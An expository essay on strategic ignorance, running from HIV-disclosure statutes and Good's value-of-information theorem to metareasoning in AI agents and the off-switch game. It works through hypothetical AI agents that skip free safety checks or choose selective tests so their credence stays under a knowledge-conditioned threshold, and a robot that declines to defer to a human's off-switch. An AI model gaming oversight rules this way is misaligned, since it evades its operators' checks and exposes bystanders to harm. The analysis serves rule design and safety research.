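# Strategic ignorance and agents' incentives not to compute consequences

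## What strategic ignorance is, and why computation matters

Strategic ignorance is the choice not to learn a fact, or not to work it out, because knowing it would leave the chooser worse off. The usual example is a man who suspects he has a sexually transmitted infection but avoids getting tested. A positive result would let him start treatment. But if he then had sex without telling his partner, he would be knowingly endangering that person, which is a crime in many places. If he never takes the test, his partner is in at least as much danger, but he might not be committing a crime.

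Florida has a statute of this shape. In the January 2025 text, which appears in FindLaw's *Florida Statutes Title XXIX. Public Health § 384.24. Unlawful acts*, a person with HIV breaks the law by having sex "when such person knows he or she is infected" and has learned that sex can transmit the virus, unless the partner knew of the infection and consented. The Florida Senate's *384.24 Unlawful acts* has the same condition for syphilis, chlamydia, genital herpes and several other infections. Take away the knowledge and the offence goes too, though the partner is no safer. The editorial *HIV transmission should be decriminalized* drew the obvious consequence: nobody can logically accuse a man of wilful transmission if he does not know his status, so the fear of a charge may keep people away from testing. (Courts sometimes treat deliberate avoidance as if it were knowledge, which narrows the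 escape without closing it.)

There is little evidence on how many people act on this incentive. Kesler, Kaul and colleagues (2018), in *Prosecution of non-disclosure of HIV status*, asked HIV-negative men at a Toronto clinic how concern about prosecution would affect their decision to get tested. Of the 124 who gave a usable answer, 9 said it would make them less likely to test, 25 said more likely, and 90 said it made no difference. All of them had already agreed to an HIV test as part of the study, so the sample probably missed the men most frightened by the law.

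Comparisons between American states do not settle it either. The law-review note *Criminal law and HIV testing* found that at-risk people in states with HIV-specific statutes were no less likely to report a recent test, although fewer people reported testing where newspapers covered criminalization more. *Associations between HIV testing and multilevel stigmas among gay men* (Dibble, Murray and colleagues, 2022) estimated about 5% less testing under such laws across nine urban areas. But that figure is statistically adjusted, and the raw counts show the opposite. Roughly 98% of the men at sites with HIV-specific criminal laws had tested within two years, against 77% at the other sites, where Portland, Oregon pulled the figure down. An estimate from nine sites that changes sign after adjustment deserves little weight. In theory these laws give people an incentive not to get tested, but most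 of the people who face it seem to get tested anyway.

### Other reasons for not finding out

People avoid information for many reasons, most of which have nothing to do with strategy. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel use the wider term "deliberate ignorance", which they define as "the conscious individual or collective choice not to seek or use information" (quoted in Kornhauser, *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance*). Strategic ignorance is narrower, and it helps to separate it from the other kinds.

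The most familiar concept related to strategic ignorance is rational ignorance, in which someone stays uninformed because finding out would take more time, effort or money than the answer is worth. Someone who skips the forty pages of terms on a phone contract saves an hour, but would happily take the information if it required no effort. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, distinguish this from active avoidance, which requires that a person knows the information is available and either has free access to it or would turn it down even if access were free. They admit that this distinction is hard to apply, because nearly all information takes some time, effort or money to get. A patient who skips an expensive test may be saving money, avoiding the answer, or both, and she can cite the expense, to herself as well as to others, when her real motive is different.

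People also avoid painful news. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ganguly and Tasoff offered people tests for two herpes viruses. Five percent of participants gave up $10 to avoid learning their result for the first virus, and 16% did so for the second, which most of them thought more serious. This makes little sense on the classic economic view, in which information is valuable only when it improves choices. Brown and Walasek, in *Models of Deliberate Ignorance in Individual Choice*, review newer models in which a belief can itself please or hurt, so a patient may weigh better treatment against the misery of a bad diagnosis. Dread of bad news probably explains most of the herpes result, although motives are mixed, since genital herpes is also on Florida's list.

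In strategic ignorance, an agent avoids a belief because of the harm it would lead to, such as a penalty, a new duty, or the loss of an option. The belief itself need not be unpleasant, so the idea can apply to a computer program that feels no dread.

Simple inattention is a separate case. Kornhauser imagines a student who fills her timetable with psychology, economics and political science. He asks whether she has chosen to be ignorant of physics, and whether the answer depends on her having considered physics at all. Brown and Walasek count more things as choices, because people are often unaware of their own reasons and may avoid a medical test without consciously deciding to. Their broader reading is more useful for programs, because it replaces a question about consciousness with one that an experimenter can try to answer. The experimenter can remove the penalty for knowing and see whether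 the agent now looks. If it does, the penalty was keeping it ignorant. Removing the penalty will not change the behaviour of someone who never thought of the test, or of someone who avoids it because they dread the diagnosis.

### Credence, expected utility and rules about knowledge

Knowing is usually a matter of degree. A *credence* is the probability that an agent gives to a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). In Kornhauser's example, a woman named Liza has a parent with Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disease. Before any test, her credence that she will have it too is 0.5. In another case, Liza learns that her brother carries the sickle cell trait, so at least one of their parents must carry it. If only one does, her own chance is 0.5, and if both do, it is higher, so her credence should be somewhat above 0.5. That credence is reasonable, but she still doesn't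 know whether she carries the trait.

Credences matter because agents act on them. The standard model of a rational agent assigns each outcome a number, its *utility*, for how good the agent considers that outcome. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the outcomes' utilities, each weighted by the agent's credence that the action will lead to that outcome. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Normally, a new fact affects this average by changing the agent's credences. The agent then makes a better-informed choice, so learning the fact can only help or make no difference in expectation.

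A *knowledge-conditioned constraint* is a rule or penalty that applies only if the agent knows a certain fact, or believes it strongly enough. Florida's statute is an example. A constraint that applies once credence reaches a specific number, such as 0.95, is a *threshold rule*. Under any such constraint, learning the fact changes the odds and also changes which actions are open to the agent, or the penalties they carry. If the second effect is bad enough, it can outweigh the first.

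A person can sometimes have both the information and the excuse of ignorance by hiding what they know. The man in the opening example could take a home test, tell nobody, and rely on a prosecutor never finding out, because his punishment depends on other people's evidence that he knew. An agent whose rule is part of its own decision procedure can't do this, at least if the rule works as written. The procedure takes the agent's credence itself as input, so only real ignorance will keep the rule from applying.

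### Facts not observed and facts not worked out

An agent may not know a fact because it has not observed it, as when a patient has not opened the envelope containing a blood test result. An agent may also have all the relevant information but not have worked out what follows from it. For example, the position on a chessboard and the rules of the game determine whether White can force mate in six moves, but a player who knows both may still not know the answer. Textbook decision theory mostly leaves out this second kind of ignorance, because it models agents as though they had already drawn every conclusion from their evidence, which no real agent has done.

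Researchers have noted that this kind of ignorance can be motivated in people too. Kornhauser points out that someone can deliberately fail to process her evidence properly. For Golman and colleagues, avoidance includes any process that spares a person the conclusion an unbiased analysis would reach. One of their examples is a negotiation experiment by Babcock and colleagues, in which plaintiffs and defendants read the same case file, predicted the judge's ruling, and were paid for accuracy. Those who learned which side they were on before reading the file made far more biased predictions than those who learned it afterwards, and they reached a costly deadlock more often.

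Organisations are a clearer case, because much of a company's information sits in databases that no employee has read. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes a formal measure of corporate knowledge based on how easily and reliably the firm's systems could produce an answer. On this account, a firm is wilfully blind when it deliberately avoids an answer that an easy and reliable process would have given. The paper's examples include disabling a search index that the firm knows to contain incriminating data, and skipping simple validation steps that would have exposed a model's flaws.

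Those two examples differ because disabling an index is an act, while skipping a check is only an omission, as is never typing the query. An act happens at a certain time, and an investigator may find a record of it. Most avoidance of unobserved facts also involves an act, as when a patient cancels an appointment or leaves a sealed envelope in a drawer. To stay ignorant of an uncomputed fact, an agent only has to decide to stop thinking or to think about something else, and that decision looks the same as stopping because it has enough information.

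### An agent that decides what to think about

Any agent with limited time constantly has to decide which computations to run and when to stop. *Metalevel control* is the process of making these decisions. In people it is mostly habit. In a program it can be an explicit component that estimates whether each possible piece of reasoning is likely to improve the final choice enough to justify the computing time.

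Suppose a program schedules water releases from a reservoir to sell electricity. Using the water level, a map of the valley and a model of the river's flow, it can simulate any release and find out, almost for certain, whether the fields downstream will flood. It does not have to run the simulation before it acts. A fast release at the evening peak earns 100, and a slow one, which never floods anything, earns 60. From past seasons, the program has a credence of 0.2 that tonight's fast release would flood the fields. Its operators want it to earn money, but they have added a threshold rule that forbids a release if the program's credence in a flood is 0.95 or more. Its objective does not otherwise account for flood damage.

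If the program skips the simulation, its credence stays at 0.2, the rule does not apply, and it earns 100. If it runs the simulation, then with probability 0.8 it learns that the fields are safe and earns 100, and with probability 0.2 it learns that they will flood and must use the slow release, which earns 60. Its expected earnings are 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92. Running the simulation therefore lowers its expected earnings by 8, even when computing time is free. A metalevel controller that chooses computations by their effect on expected earnings will skip the simulation, and the fields will flood about one night in five without the program ever breaking the rule.

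This counts as avoidance rather than an attempt to save computing time, because the program skips the simulation even when running it would take no time at all. An auditor would have trouble seeing that from the outside, because the program also didn't simulate the release's effects on fish, the ferry timetable, and many other things, and the reasons for nearly all of these omissions were innocent. Real simulations also always take some computing time, so saving time is always an available excuse.

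Researchers have begun to ask whether existing AI systems behave similarly. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) applies the hypothesis of strategic ignorance to language models that can choose whether to inspect safety evidence before a deployment. Those models are choosing whether to observe something, whereas the reservoir program raises the harder case in which the agent already has all the data.

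Such an agent might be able to keep to the letter of a rule by not running the simulation. The arithmetic makes this look easy, perhaps easier than it is. To work out that the simulation was worth skipping, the controller had to use the one-in-five chance of a flood and the loss of 40 from a bad result, so it already had a fair idea of what the simulation might show.

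## When learning a fact makes an agent worse off

The reservoir program expects to lose 8 by running a free simulation. In standard decision theory this shouldn't happen, because free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that uses it well. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967. The proof is valid, so one of its assumptions must not hold for the program. We can work out when strategic ignorance benefits an agent by identifying that assumption.

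### Good's theorem

Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes the puzzle. Someone is thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse, which has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride, and another given that and many other facts about the race. Ayer, who was criticising a view of probability on which both figures are equally correct, asked why anyone should prefer to bet on the second. Good answered that a bettor can expect to do at least as well, and sometimes better, by using more evidence. Frank Ramsey had proved much the same thing in an unpublished note of the 1920s, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

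The proof needs only a little notation. An agent must choose one act from a fixed list. Let U(a, s) be the utility of act a if the world is in state s, and let p(s) be the agent's credence in s. An agent that chooses now takes the act with the highest expected utility, so choosing now is worth

N = max over a of Σₛ p(s) U(a, s).

Suppose the agent can first run a free experiment. After a result e, its credence in each state becomes p(s | e), the probability of s given e. (Philosophers call this way of updating *conditionalization*.) It then takes whichever act is best by its new credences. Before the experiment, that plan is worth

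L = Σₑ p(e) × [max over a of Σₛ p(s | e) U(a, s)].

Let a\* be the act the agent would choose now, and let N be its expected value. If the agent ran the experiment and then did a\* whatever the result, the expected value would still be exactly N, because averaging the new credences over all the possible results gives back the old ones. But the agent can instead take the best act available after each result, which is at least as good as a\*. So L, the expected value of experimenting before choosing, is at least N, and it is strictly greater if any possible result would make some other act better than a\*.

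Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, lists this argument's assumptions. The agent maximizes expected utility, in a framework that keeps states of the world separate from acts. Running the experiment does not itself lower the agent's utility, and it leaves the world and the available acts unchanged. Skyrms illustrates how an experiment can violate this last condition with an old comedy routine in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check. The agent must also be certain that it will update correctly and then choose the best act. A prisoner who expects his captor to make him believe the opposite of whatever he sees should not bother looking.

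The assumption that matters most for strategic ignorance is that an agent's payoff doesn't depend on what it believes. This is easy to miss because it is built into the notation U(a, s), which includes only the act and the state of the world. Two agents who do the same thing in the same circumstances get the same payoff, even if only one of them knew what would happen. A knowledge-conditioned constraint removes this assumption.

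Other assumptions in the argument can be relaxed. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to evidence that makes a claim more probable but not certain. Skyrms extends it further, to an agent that only thinks about a subject and observes nothing new. The theorem still holds as long as the agent treats the coming change as genuine learning, so that its expected future credence equals its present one. This matters for the reservoir program, which already has all its data and would only be working out what follows from it.

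### A penalty that depends on credence

Suppose an agent can act, which gains 10, or refrain, which gains 0. Its credence that the act is harmful is 0.3, and a threshold rule subtracts 50 from the payoff of acting if that credence is 0.5 or more. The agent could check, without reducing its payoff, and learn for certain whether the act is harmful.

If the agent skips the check, its credence stays under the threshold, so it acts and earns 10. If it runs the check, there is a 0.7 chance that it finds the act harmless and earns 10, and a 0.3 chance that it finds the act harmful. Acting would then bring 10 − 50 = −40, so the agent refrains and gets 0. Its expected payoff with the check is therefore 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is 3 less than if it stays ignorant, so it would give up as much as 3 to avoid the check.

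Under an alternative to the threshold rule, the agent is charged 50 for actual harm, whatever it believed. Acting without checking then has an expected payoff of 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −5, so an agent that doesn't check will refrain and get 0. Checking still yields 7, so the check is worth 7 to the agent.

An agent that runs the check gets 7 under either rule, because its credence then matches the facts and both rules penalize it for the same acts. The rules differ only for an agent that hasn't run the check. Under the threshold rule, that agent receives no penalty for an act with a 30% chance of causing harm.

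Good's proof assumes that an agent that checks and then acts regardless of the result does exactly as well as one that never checked. This isn't true under the threshold rule. Acting regardless earns 10 after a good result and −40 after a bad one, an average of −5, while an agent that never checked gets 10.

Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives an everyday case with the same structure. You are choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and you would prefer the novel for its suspense. Somebody offers you a plot summary first. Reading it would spoil the novel, and you would have to settle for the biography. Your enjoyment of the novel depends on your not knowing who the villain is, whoever that is, just as the penalty of 50 depends on the agent's credence and would apply even if the act turned out to be harmless.

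A defender of the theorem can say that these aren't counterexamples. One reader replied under Schwarz's post that reading a spoiled novel is a different act from reading an unspoiled one. Another defense is that the information was never free, since it came with a hidden penalty. I think these are mostly different ways of describing the same loss. In the running example, the hidden penalty would be a 0.3 chance of losing 10, an expected loss of 3, as before. In practice, it matters more that the penalty comes from the rule, so whoever writes the rule can change it.

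### The shape of the payoff curve

A general way to test whether information can hurt an agent is to plot the payoff of its best available act against its credence in harm, q. Under the charge for actual harm, acting is worth 10 − 50q and refraining is worth 0, so the curve slopes down from 10 at q = 0 to 0 at q = 0.2 and then stays flat. Under the threshold rule, the curve stays at 10 until q reaches 0.5 and then drops straight to 0.

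A check moves the agent from its present credence to one of several new ones, which must average to the present credence when weighted by their probabilities. If the agent expected the check to raise its credence, it should have raised it already. So when a check has two possible results, we can mark the two resulting points on the curve and join them with a straight line. At the present credence, the height of the line is the expected payoff from checking, and the height of the curve is the payoff from not checking.

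A curve is *convex* if no straight line joining two of its points passes below it. If the curve is convex, information can't hurt, whatever the agent's credence and the check. If it isn't, some check will hurt an agent with some credence. In Good's setting the curve is always convex, because the expected utility of each act is a straight line in q, and taking the highest of several straight lines at each point gives a convex curve. Skyrms reproduces the diagram of this in Ramsey's note.

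The threshold curve fails the test at its drop. A full check sends credence to 0, where the payoff is 10, or to 1, where the payoff is 0. At q = 0.3, the line between those two points has a height of 7 and the curve is at 10, so checking again gives a loss of 3. At q = 0.7, the line is at 3 and the curve is at 0, so the same check helps.

A penalty can depend on belief without creating this problem. If the penalty for acting were 50 times the agent's credence in harm, the curve would be the same as for the actual-harm charge, and the agent would welcome a check. This is one reason designers might prefer a sliding penalty to a sharp threshold. Good's assumption guarantees a convex curve, but some rules that break the assumption also produce one.

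Dread of bad news can also make an agent worse off for learning a fact. *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*, by Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues, describes a model of HIV testing in which a positive result makes the person pay more attention to a painful belief. That extra pain can outweigh the value of treatment and of satisfied curiosity.

### Selective inquiry

So far the agent could only run a perfect check or none. Real agents can usually choose among many partial checks, which gives them another way to exploit a threshold.

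Suppose the agent's starting credence in harm is 0.7 and everything else stays the same. If it doesn't check, the rule applies, so it refrains and gets 0. If it checks fully, it has a 0.3 chance of learning that the act is harmless, which gives it an expected payoff of 3. The agent now does better by checking than by staying ignorant, so we might expect it to investigate properly.

The agent can do better with a less accurate test. Suppose a test always passes a harmless act but catches only about 59% of harmful ones. If the test raises an alarm, the agent knows the act is harmful and refrains. If the act passes, the agent's credence in harm falls to 0.49, just under the threshold, and the agent acts. The act passes about 59% of the time (the two percentages match only because of the numbers chosen), so the expected payoff is about 5.9.

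| Inquiry at a starting credence of 0.7 | Chance of acting | Expected payoff | Chance of doing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full check | 0.30 | 3 | 0 |
| Selective check, ending at 0.49 or 1 | 0.59 | 5.9 | 0.29 |

This is *selective inquiry*, which means choosing or stopping checks so that the agent's credence tends to end on the convenient side of a threshold. Almost half of the acts the agent takes are harmful, though it would have done no harm if it had checked fully or not at all. The agent never deceives itself. When its credence that an act is harmful is 0.49, the act is harmful 49% of the time, so an auditor who compared its credences with what happened would find them perfectly calibrated.

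An agent could get about the same result as a test with exactly the right error rate by running many tests that each move its credence only slightly. It would stop as soon as its credence in harm fell below 0.5, and otherwise keep going until it was nearly certain of harm.

According to *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, a rational agent can't expect new information to shift its beliefs in any particular direction on average. The final credences here must therefore average 0.7, and since none can be higher than 1, the chance of ending below 0.5 must be less than 0.6. The payoff from selective inquiry can therefore approach 6 but never reach it.

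The same calculation appears in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which models a prosecutor who wants a conviction regardless of guilt and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both start with a credence of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, and the judge sees the result and knows how the investigation worked. With no evidence, the judge acquits. With a perfect investigation, the judge convicts only the guilty, who are 30% of defendants. But the prosecutor can choose an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and just enough of the innocent that an incriminating result raises the judge's credence to 0.5, which is enough to convict. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, half of whom are innocent.

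These are the numbers of the running example, with "guilty" replaced by "harmless" and "convict" by "act". The agent plays both the prosecutor, by choosing its own investigation, and the judge, by applying a fixed rule to the resulting credence. Requiring honest credences doesn't solve the problem, because the judge is never fooled and the rule is already applied to an honest credence.

When a rule demands stronger proof of harm before it forbids an action, an agent that wants to act can gain more from selective inquiry. Suppose the reservoir program begins a stormy night with a credence of 0.97 that the fast release will flood the fields. Its rule forbids the release at 0.95 or above, a threshold an operator might choose so that the program doesn't stop for every small doubt. A full simulation would clear the fast release 3% of the time. A selective one, ending either just under 0.95 or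 at certainty, could clear it almost 60% of the time, because credence only has to fall by a little over 0.02. About 95% of those releases would cause a flood.

### The same incentive in a causal diagram

A *causal influence diagram* can show where the incentive comes from without any of these numbers. It represents an agent's situation as variables joined by arrows. Some of the variables are the agent's decisions, some are its payoffs, and the rest are facts about the world. An ordinary arrow means that one variable affects another. A dotted arrow into a decision, called an information link, means that the agent sees the variable the arrow starts from before it chooses.

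*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses these diagrams to work out what an agent would gain by observing a variable. An agent has an *observation incentive* for a variable if the best expected utility it can reach is strictly higher with an information link from that variable than without one. In the paper's example, a system recommends how many calories a person should eat to improve their fitness. The right answer depends on physical activity, which the system can't see, so it gains from seeing a step count. It gains nothing more from an estimate of walking distance calculated from the same step count.

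The definition covers only cases where observing helps. Adding an information link by itself can't hurt, since the agent can ignore what it sees, as in Good's proof. To represent a threshold rule we have to add the agent's credence as a separate variable that affects the payoff:

```
Charge for actual harm:    harm → result ⇢ act → payoff
                           harm → payoff

Threshold rule:            harm → result ⇢ act → payoff
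                           result → credence → payoff
```

Everitt and colleagues also ask which variables an agent would gain by influencing, and they distinguish two reasons. If a variable can affect the payoff only through the agent's decision, the agent may gain by making it more informative. In their example, new firmware that made the step counter more accurate would help the system choose better. If the variable can affect the payoff without going through the decision, the agent may gain by controlling it.

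In the diagram for actual harm, the result of the check affects the payoff only through the act, so the agent benefits from a more accurate check. Under the threshold rule, the result also affects the payoff through the agent's credence, and harm has no direct effect on the payoff. The agent therefore gains by controlling the result, and accuracy as such has no value to it. This explains why an agent with an initial credence of 0.7 that the act is harmful would choose a test that misses 41% of harmful acts over a perfect one, even when both are free.

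The agent has less control than the diagram suggests, because it can choose which honest test to run but not what to believe afterwards. If it rigged a test to pass everything, it would know that a pass meant nothing, and its credence would stay at 0.7.

### Agents that avoid information for other reasons

The agent in the running example is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer facing an awkward rule. Good's theorem also fails for some agents that face no such rule, because they choose or update differently.

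Some agents are especially averse to bad outcomes. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, an agent may give the worst case more weight than its probability would justify. Suppose an agent starts from the worst outcome and multiplies each possible improvement by the square of the chance of getting at least that much. It is offered a bet that wins 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 8 otherwise, which it values at −8 + 0.9² × 18 = 6.58. A free test gives a warning for half of losing bets and a tenth of winning ones. After a warning, this agent would refuse the bet. But 9 out of 14 warnings are false, so the test would often lead it to refuse a winning bet. It values the plan of testing first at only 5.78, so it would rather not take the test. An expected-utility maximizer would take the bet even after a warning, so the test would not make it worse off.

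Some agents have only imprecise credences, such as that the chance of harm is between 0.2 and 0.6. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele show that Good's theorem doesn't hold for such agents under the plausible existing theories of how they should choose. They add that the result depends on how one handles a series of choices, which is open to dispute.

*Evidential decision theory* is another exception. It tells an agent to judge an act by how good the news of performing it would be. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box alone or take both it and a visible $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if she predicted that the agent would take it alone. An evidential decision theorist takes only the closed box. Skyrms supposes that the predictor first offers a look inside. The evidential decision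 theorist would refuse, because he would take both boxes whatever he saw, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty.

These failures depend on contested theories of choice, and I don't think they explain much strategic ignorance. A threshold rule can make an agent better off not knowing a fact even if the agent reasons exactly as textbook decision theory recommends.

### Neth on the off-switch game

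Whether an AI system would value information matters for one proposal for keeping such systems under control. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described an *off-switch game* between a robot and a human. The robot can carry out an action, do nothing, or defer to the human by proposing the action and letting her approve it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to satisfy the human's preferences but isn't sure what they are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human approves exactly those actions that benefit her, the robot can never do better than by deferring. They compared the argument to the theorem that information has non-negative value.

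In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) explains the game with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. He thinks her utility from the booking could be anything from −40 to 60, all equally likely, so booking without asking has an expected utility of 10. If he asks, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and her average utility in those cases is 30. Asking therefore has an expected utility of 18, so Rob should ask.

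Neth gives two reasons why a robot might turn down free information. It may not value learning, for instance because it is risk-averse in Buchak's sense or has imprecise credences. It may also be unsure that it will update correctly, since exact updating can take an impractical amount of computation and a sensible machine would know that its reasoning might go wrong. Neth argues that for any such doubt, however small, there is some situation in which the agent should turn down free information. This doesn't establish how often such situations come up.

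The other reason applies even to an agent that meets all of Good's assumptions. Suppose Rob now thinks Alice's utility lies between −10 and 90. Booking is worth 40, and asking her and doing as she says is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. But she might misspeak, Rob might mishear her, or she might not know what she wants. If the chance of a wrong answer is more than about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking. At 2%, he would still want to book after hearing a no, because he would think it fairly likely that the no was a mistake. Asking would not make him worse off if he were free to ignore her answer.

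Neth discusses several replies open to defenders of the off-switch game. One is to build only agents that maximize expected utility. Neth accepts that this is reasonable but points out that many people are sensitive to risk and may want their machines to be as well. Another is that Rob is right not to defer when a refusal is probably an error. I find this convincing for the hotel, where Rob gives up almost nothing by his own estimate, but that estimate might be wrong. The game was supposed to make the robot safe without anyone having to specify its goals correctly. If Rob defers only when his initial beliefs are reasonable, someone has to get those beliefs right instead.

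The game's defenders can still reply that failures to defer would be rare. Neth answers that a single failure could be catastrophic if it can't be undone, and that people send misleading signals about their preferences all the time. He leaves it to the defenders to show that AI agents are very likely to maximize expected utility, trust their own updating, and have accurate access to what people want. The game can be useful without certainty about this, but its defenders need some estimate of how often these conditions hold, which the original theorem doesn't supply.

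Even in a perfect version of the game, Rob has a reason to find out what Alice wants only because his payoff is her actual utility. Suppose instead that he received 10 for every booking, with a penalty of 50 only if he booked while at least 50% confident that she objected. If he started out 30% confident that she objected, he would face the running example again and would do better not to ask.

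## How an agent can choose what not to compute

A program that could work something out before acting faces a decision similar to Rob's, but about its own reasoning rather than whether to ask somebody else a question. *Rational metareasoning* is a theory of how to make such decisions well, and it uses the same arithmetic as Good's theorem. Good proposed in 1968 that a chess program should choose which lines of play to explore by how much it expects each to improve its move. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea from Good's proposal to Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who developed it around 1990 and applied it to Othello with encouraging results.

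### Thinking as a series of choices

A chess program makes decisions at two levels. At the *object level* it picks a move, which changes the board. At the *metalevel* it picks a computation, such as following one line of play further, which doesn't change the board but may change the program's estimate of each move. Under the theory, expected utility is the standard for both choices.

*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), which applies the theory to language models, defines the value of a computation in terms of belief states. Let b be the agent's present beliefs, c a computation, and b′ the beliefs it might have afterwards. Then the *value of computation* is

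VOC(c, b) = Σ over b′ of P(b′ | c) × [max over a of E(U(a) | b′)] − max over a of E(U(a) | b) − cost(c).

The first two terms are L and N from Good's proof, with a computation in place of an experiment. L is never less than N in Good's setting, so a computation's value can be negative there only because of the resources it uses.

The agent uses this formula in a loop. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a student's summary of a chapter from Russell and Wefald's 1991 book, describes the ideal version. The agent estimates the value of each computation it could run, runs the one with the highest value, updates its beliefs, and repeats until every remaining value is negative. It then takes the act that looks best. According to Liu, an agent has reason not to compute when the result would not be worth the time or could not change the choice.

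### A free check with a negative value

In Hay and colleagues' model, an agent that stops computing receives the expected utility of its best act. A threshold rule changes that payoff by subtracting a penalty from some acts if the agent stops with too high a credence in harm.

In the running example, the agent gets 10 if it stops now, at a credence of 0.3. After a full check, its best act is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. The formula gives

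VOC = (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0) − 10 − 0 = −3.

Stopping has a value of 0, so the controller skips the check. It would make the same comparison for any other computation, and it did not need a special instruction to avoid bad news.

Now suppose the agent can also search for a better way to carry out the act. The search lowers utility by 1 and has a 40% chance of raising the gain from 10 to 15, so its value is 0.4 × 5 − 1 = 1, and the controller runs it. If the search succeeds, acting is worth 15 and the value of the check falls further below zero, to 0.7 × 15 − 15 = −4.5. No computation with a positive value is left, so the agent acts.

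Under a charge for actual harm, the same controller would reverse the order of the search and the check. Acting unchecked would have a negative expected payoff, so the check would be worth 7. The search would be worth −1 at first, because even an improved act would only break even at a credence of 0.3. The agent would therefore run the check first and look for a better method only after learning that the act was harmless.

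The penalty also means that a theorem in Hay and colleagues' paper can fail. They prove that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. But an agent that starts at a credence of 0.7 under the threshold rule gains 3 from a complete answer and almost 6 from selective inquiry. If each small test cost 0.1, the theorem's limit would be 30 tests, yet the agent could run nearly 60 before their total cost exceeded its gain. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that an agent that stops gets the plain expected utility of the best act.

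The penalty also affects when the agent stops. Hay and colleagues describe an agent choosing between an option that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is equally likely to be one third or two thirds. Each simulated success of the uncertain option doubles the odds that its rate is two thirds, and each failure halves them. If simulations take little enough compute, the best policy is to continue until successes and failures differ by two. The difference is the same in either direction because good and bad news are equally useful to the agent.

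Suppose instead that each free test halves or doubles the odds that an act is harmful, and that those odds start at two to one, a credence of about 0.67. Under the threshold rule, the agent does best to stop testing and act as soon as it has two more reassuring results than alarming ones, which lowers its credence to one third. Otherwise, it keeps testing until it is nearly certain of harm. It acts about half the time, and a third of those acts are harmful.

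### Whether the agent must already know

One objection is that an agent seems to need to know a fact to avoid it on purpose, in which case the rule already applies. For example, a man who hides a letter from himself because of its contents must have read it.

But the calculation above used only a credence of 0.3. The agent suspected harm without being confident of it, and that was enough to give the check a negative value. For an agent that will be allowed to act if it stays ignorant, the gain from skipping a full check is its credence in harm multiplied by the benefit of acting. (This assumes that the penalty is large enough to stop the agent from acting after a bad result.) With a benefit of 10 and a threshold of 0.5, the figures are:

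| Credence in harm | Payoff without a check | Payoff with a full check | Gain from not checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.30 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.49 | 10 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.51 | 0 | 4.9 | −4.9 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The gain from not checking rises with the agent's suspicion until its credence reaches the threshold, then becomes a loss. An agent with a credence of 0.51 would want a full check, because the rule already forbids the act and only a favorable result could permit it.

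So the objection limits strategic ignorance but doesn't rule it out. Compared with an agent that checks fully, an avoiding agent gains only by carrying out harmful acts that the check would have stopped, so its gain is the benefit of acting multiplied by the chance that it acts and does harm. The rule lets it act only when its credence that an act is harmful is under the threshold. If its credences are accurate, the share of its acts that are harmful must also be under the threshold, so the gain can't exceed the threshold times the benefit, which is 5 here. The same limit applies to selective inquiry. At a starting credence of 0.7, selective inquiry brought 5.9 and a full check brought 3. The difference of 2.9 is the benefit of 10 multiplied by the 0.29 chance of doing harm.

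For the reservoir program, the fast release earns 40 more than the slow one and the threshold is 0.95, so the ceiling is 38, which hardly restricts the program. The ceiling also limits only the program's gain, which may be far less than other people's losses. If the chance of a flood were 1%, skipping the simulation would gain the program 0.4, even if the flood would destroy a town.

A more ambitious agent might try to skip only the checks that would find harm. It can't do this very precisely, because expecting a check to find harm means already having a high credence in harm. If it thinks a full check has a 90% chance of finding harm, its credence in harm is already 0.9. An agent that can predict a bad result well therefore triggers the rule without running the check.

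That argument assumes that the agent has one set of beliefs, which both guides its choice of computations and determines whether the rule applies. It also assumes that the agent works out the value of each check. Either assumption can be false. An agent may calculate which unwelcome checks to skip, but it may also skip them out of a habit acquired in training, or because one part of a system knows something that another part doesn't.

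### Explicit calculation

The controller described so far calculates the value of each check directly, which is often impractical. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) explains why. Choosing the best computation is itself a hard problem, and solving it perfectly would require another level of reasoning about how to choose. For an agent that already reasons well, perfect metareasoning would probably be worse than none, since it would reach the same answer with more computation. A moderate amount of metareasoning can be better than either extreme.

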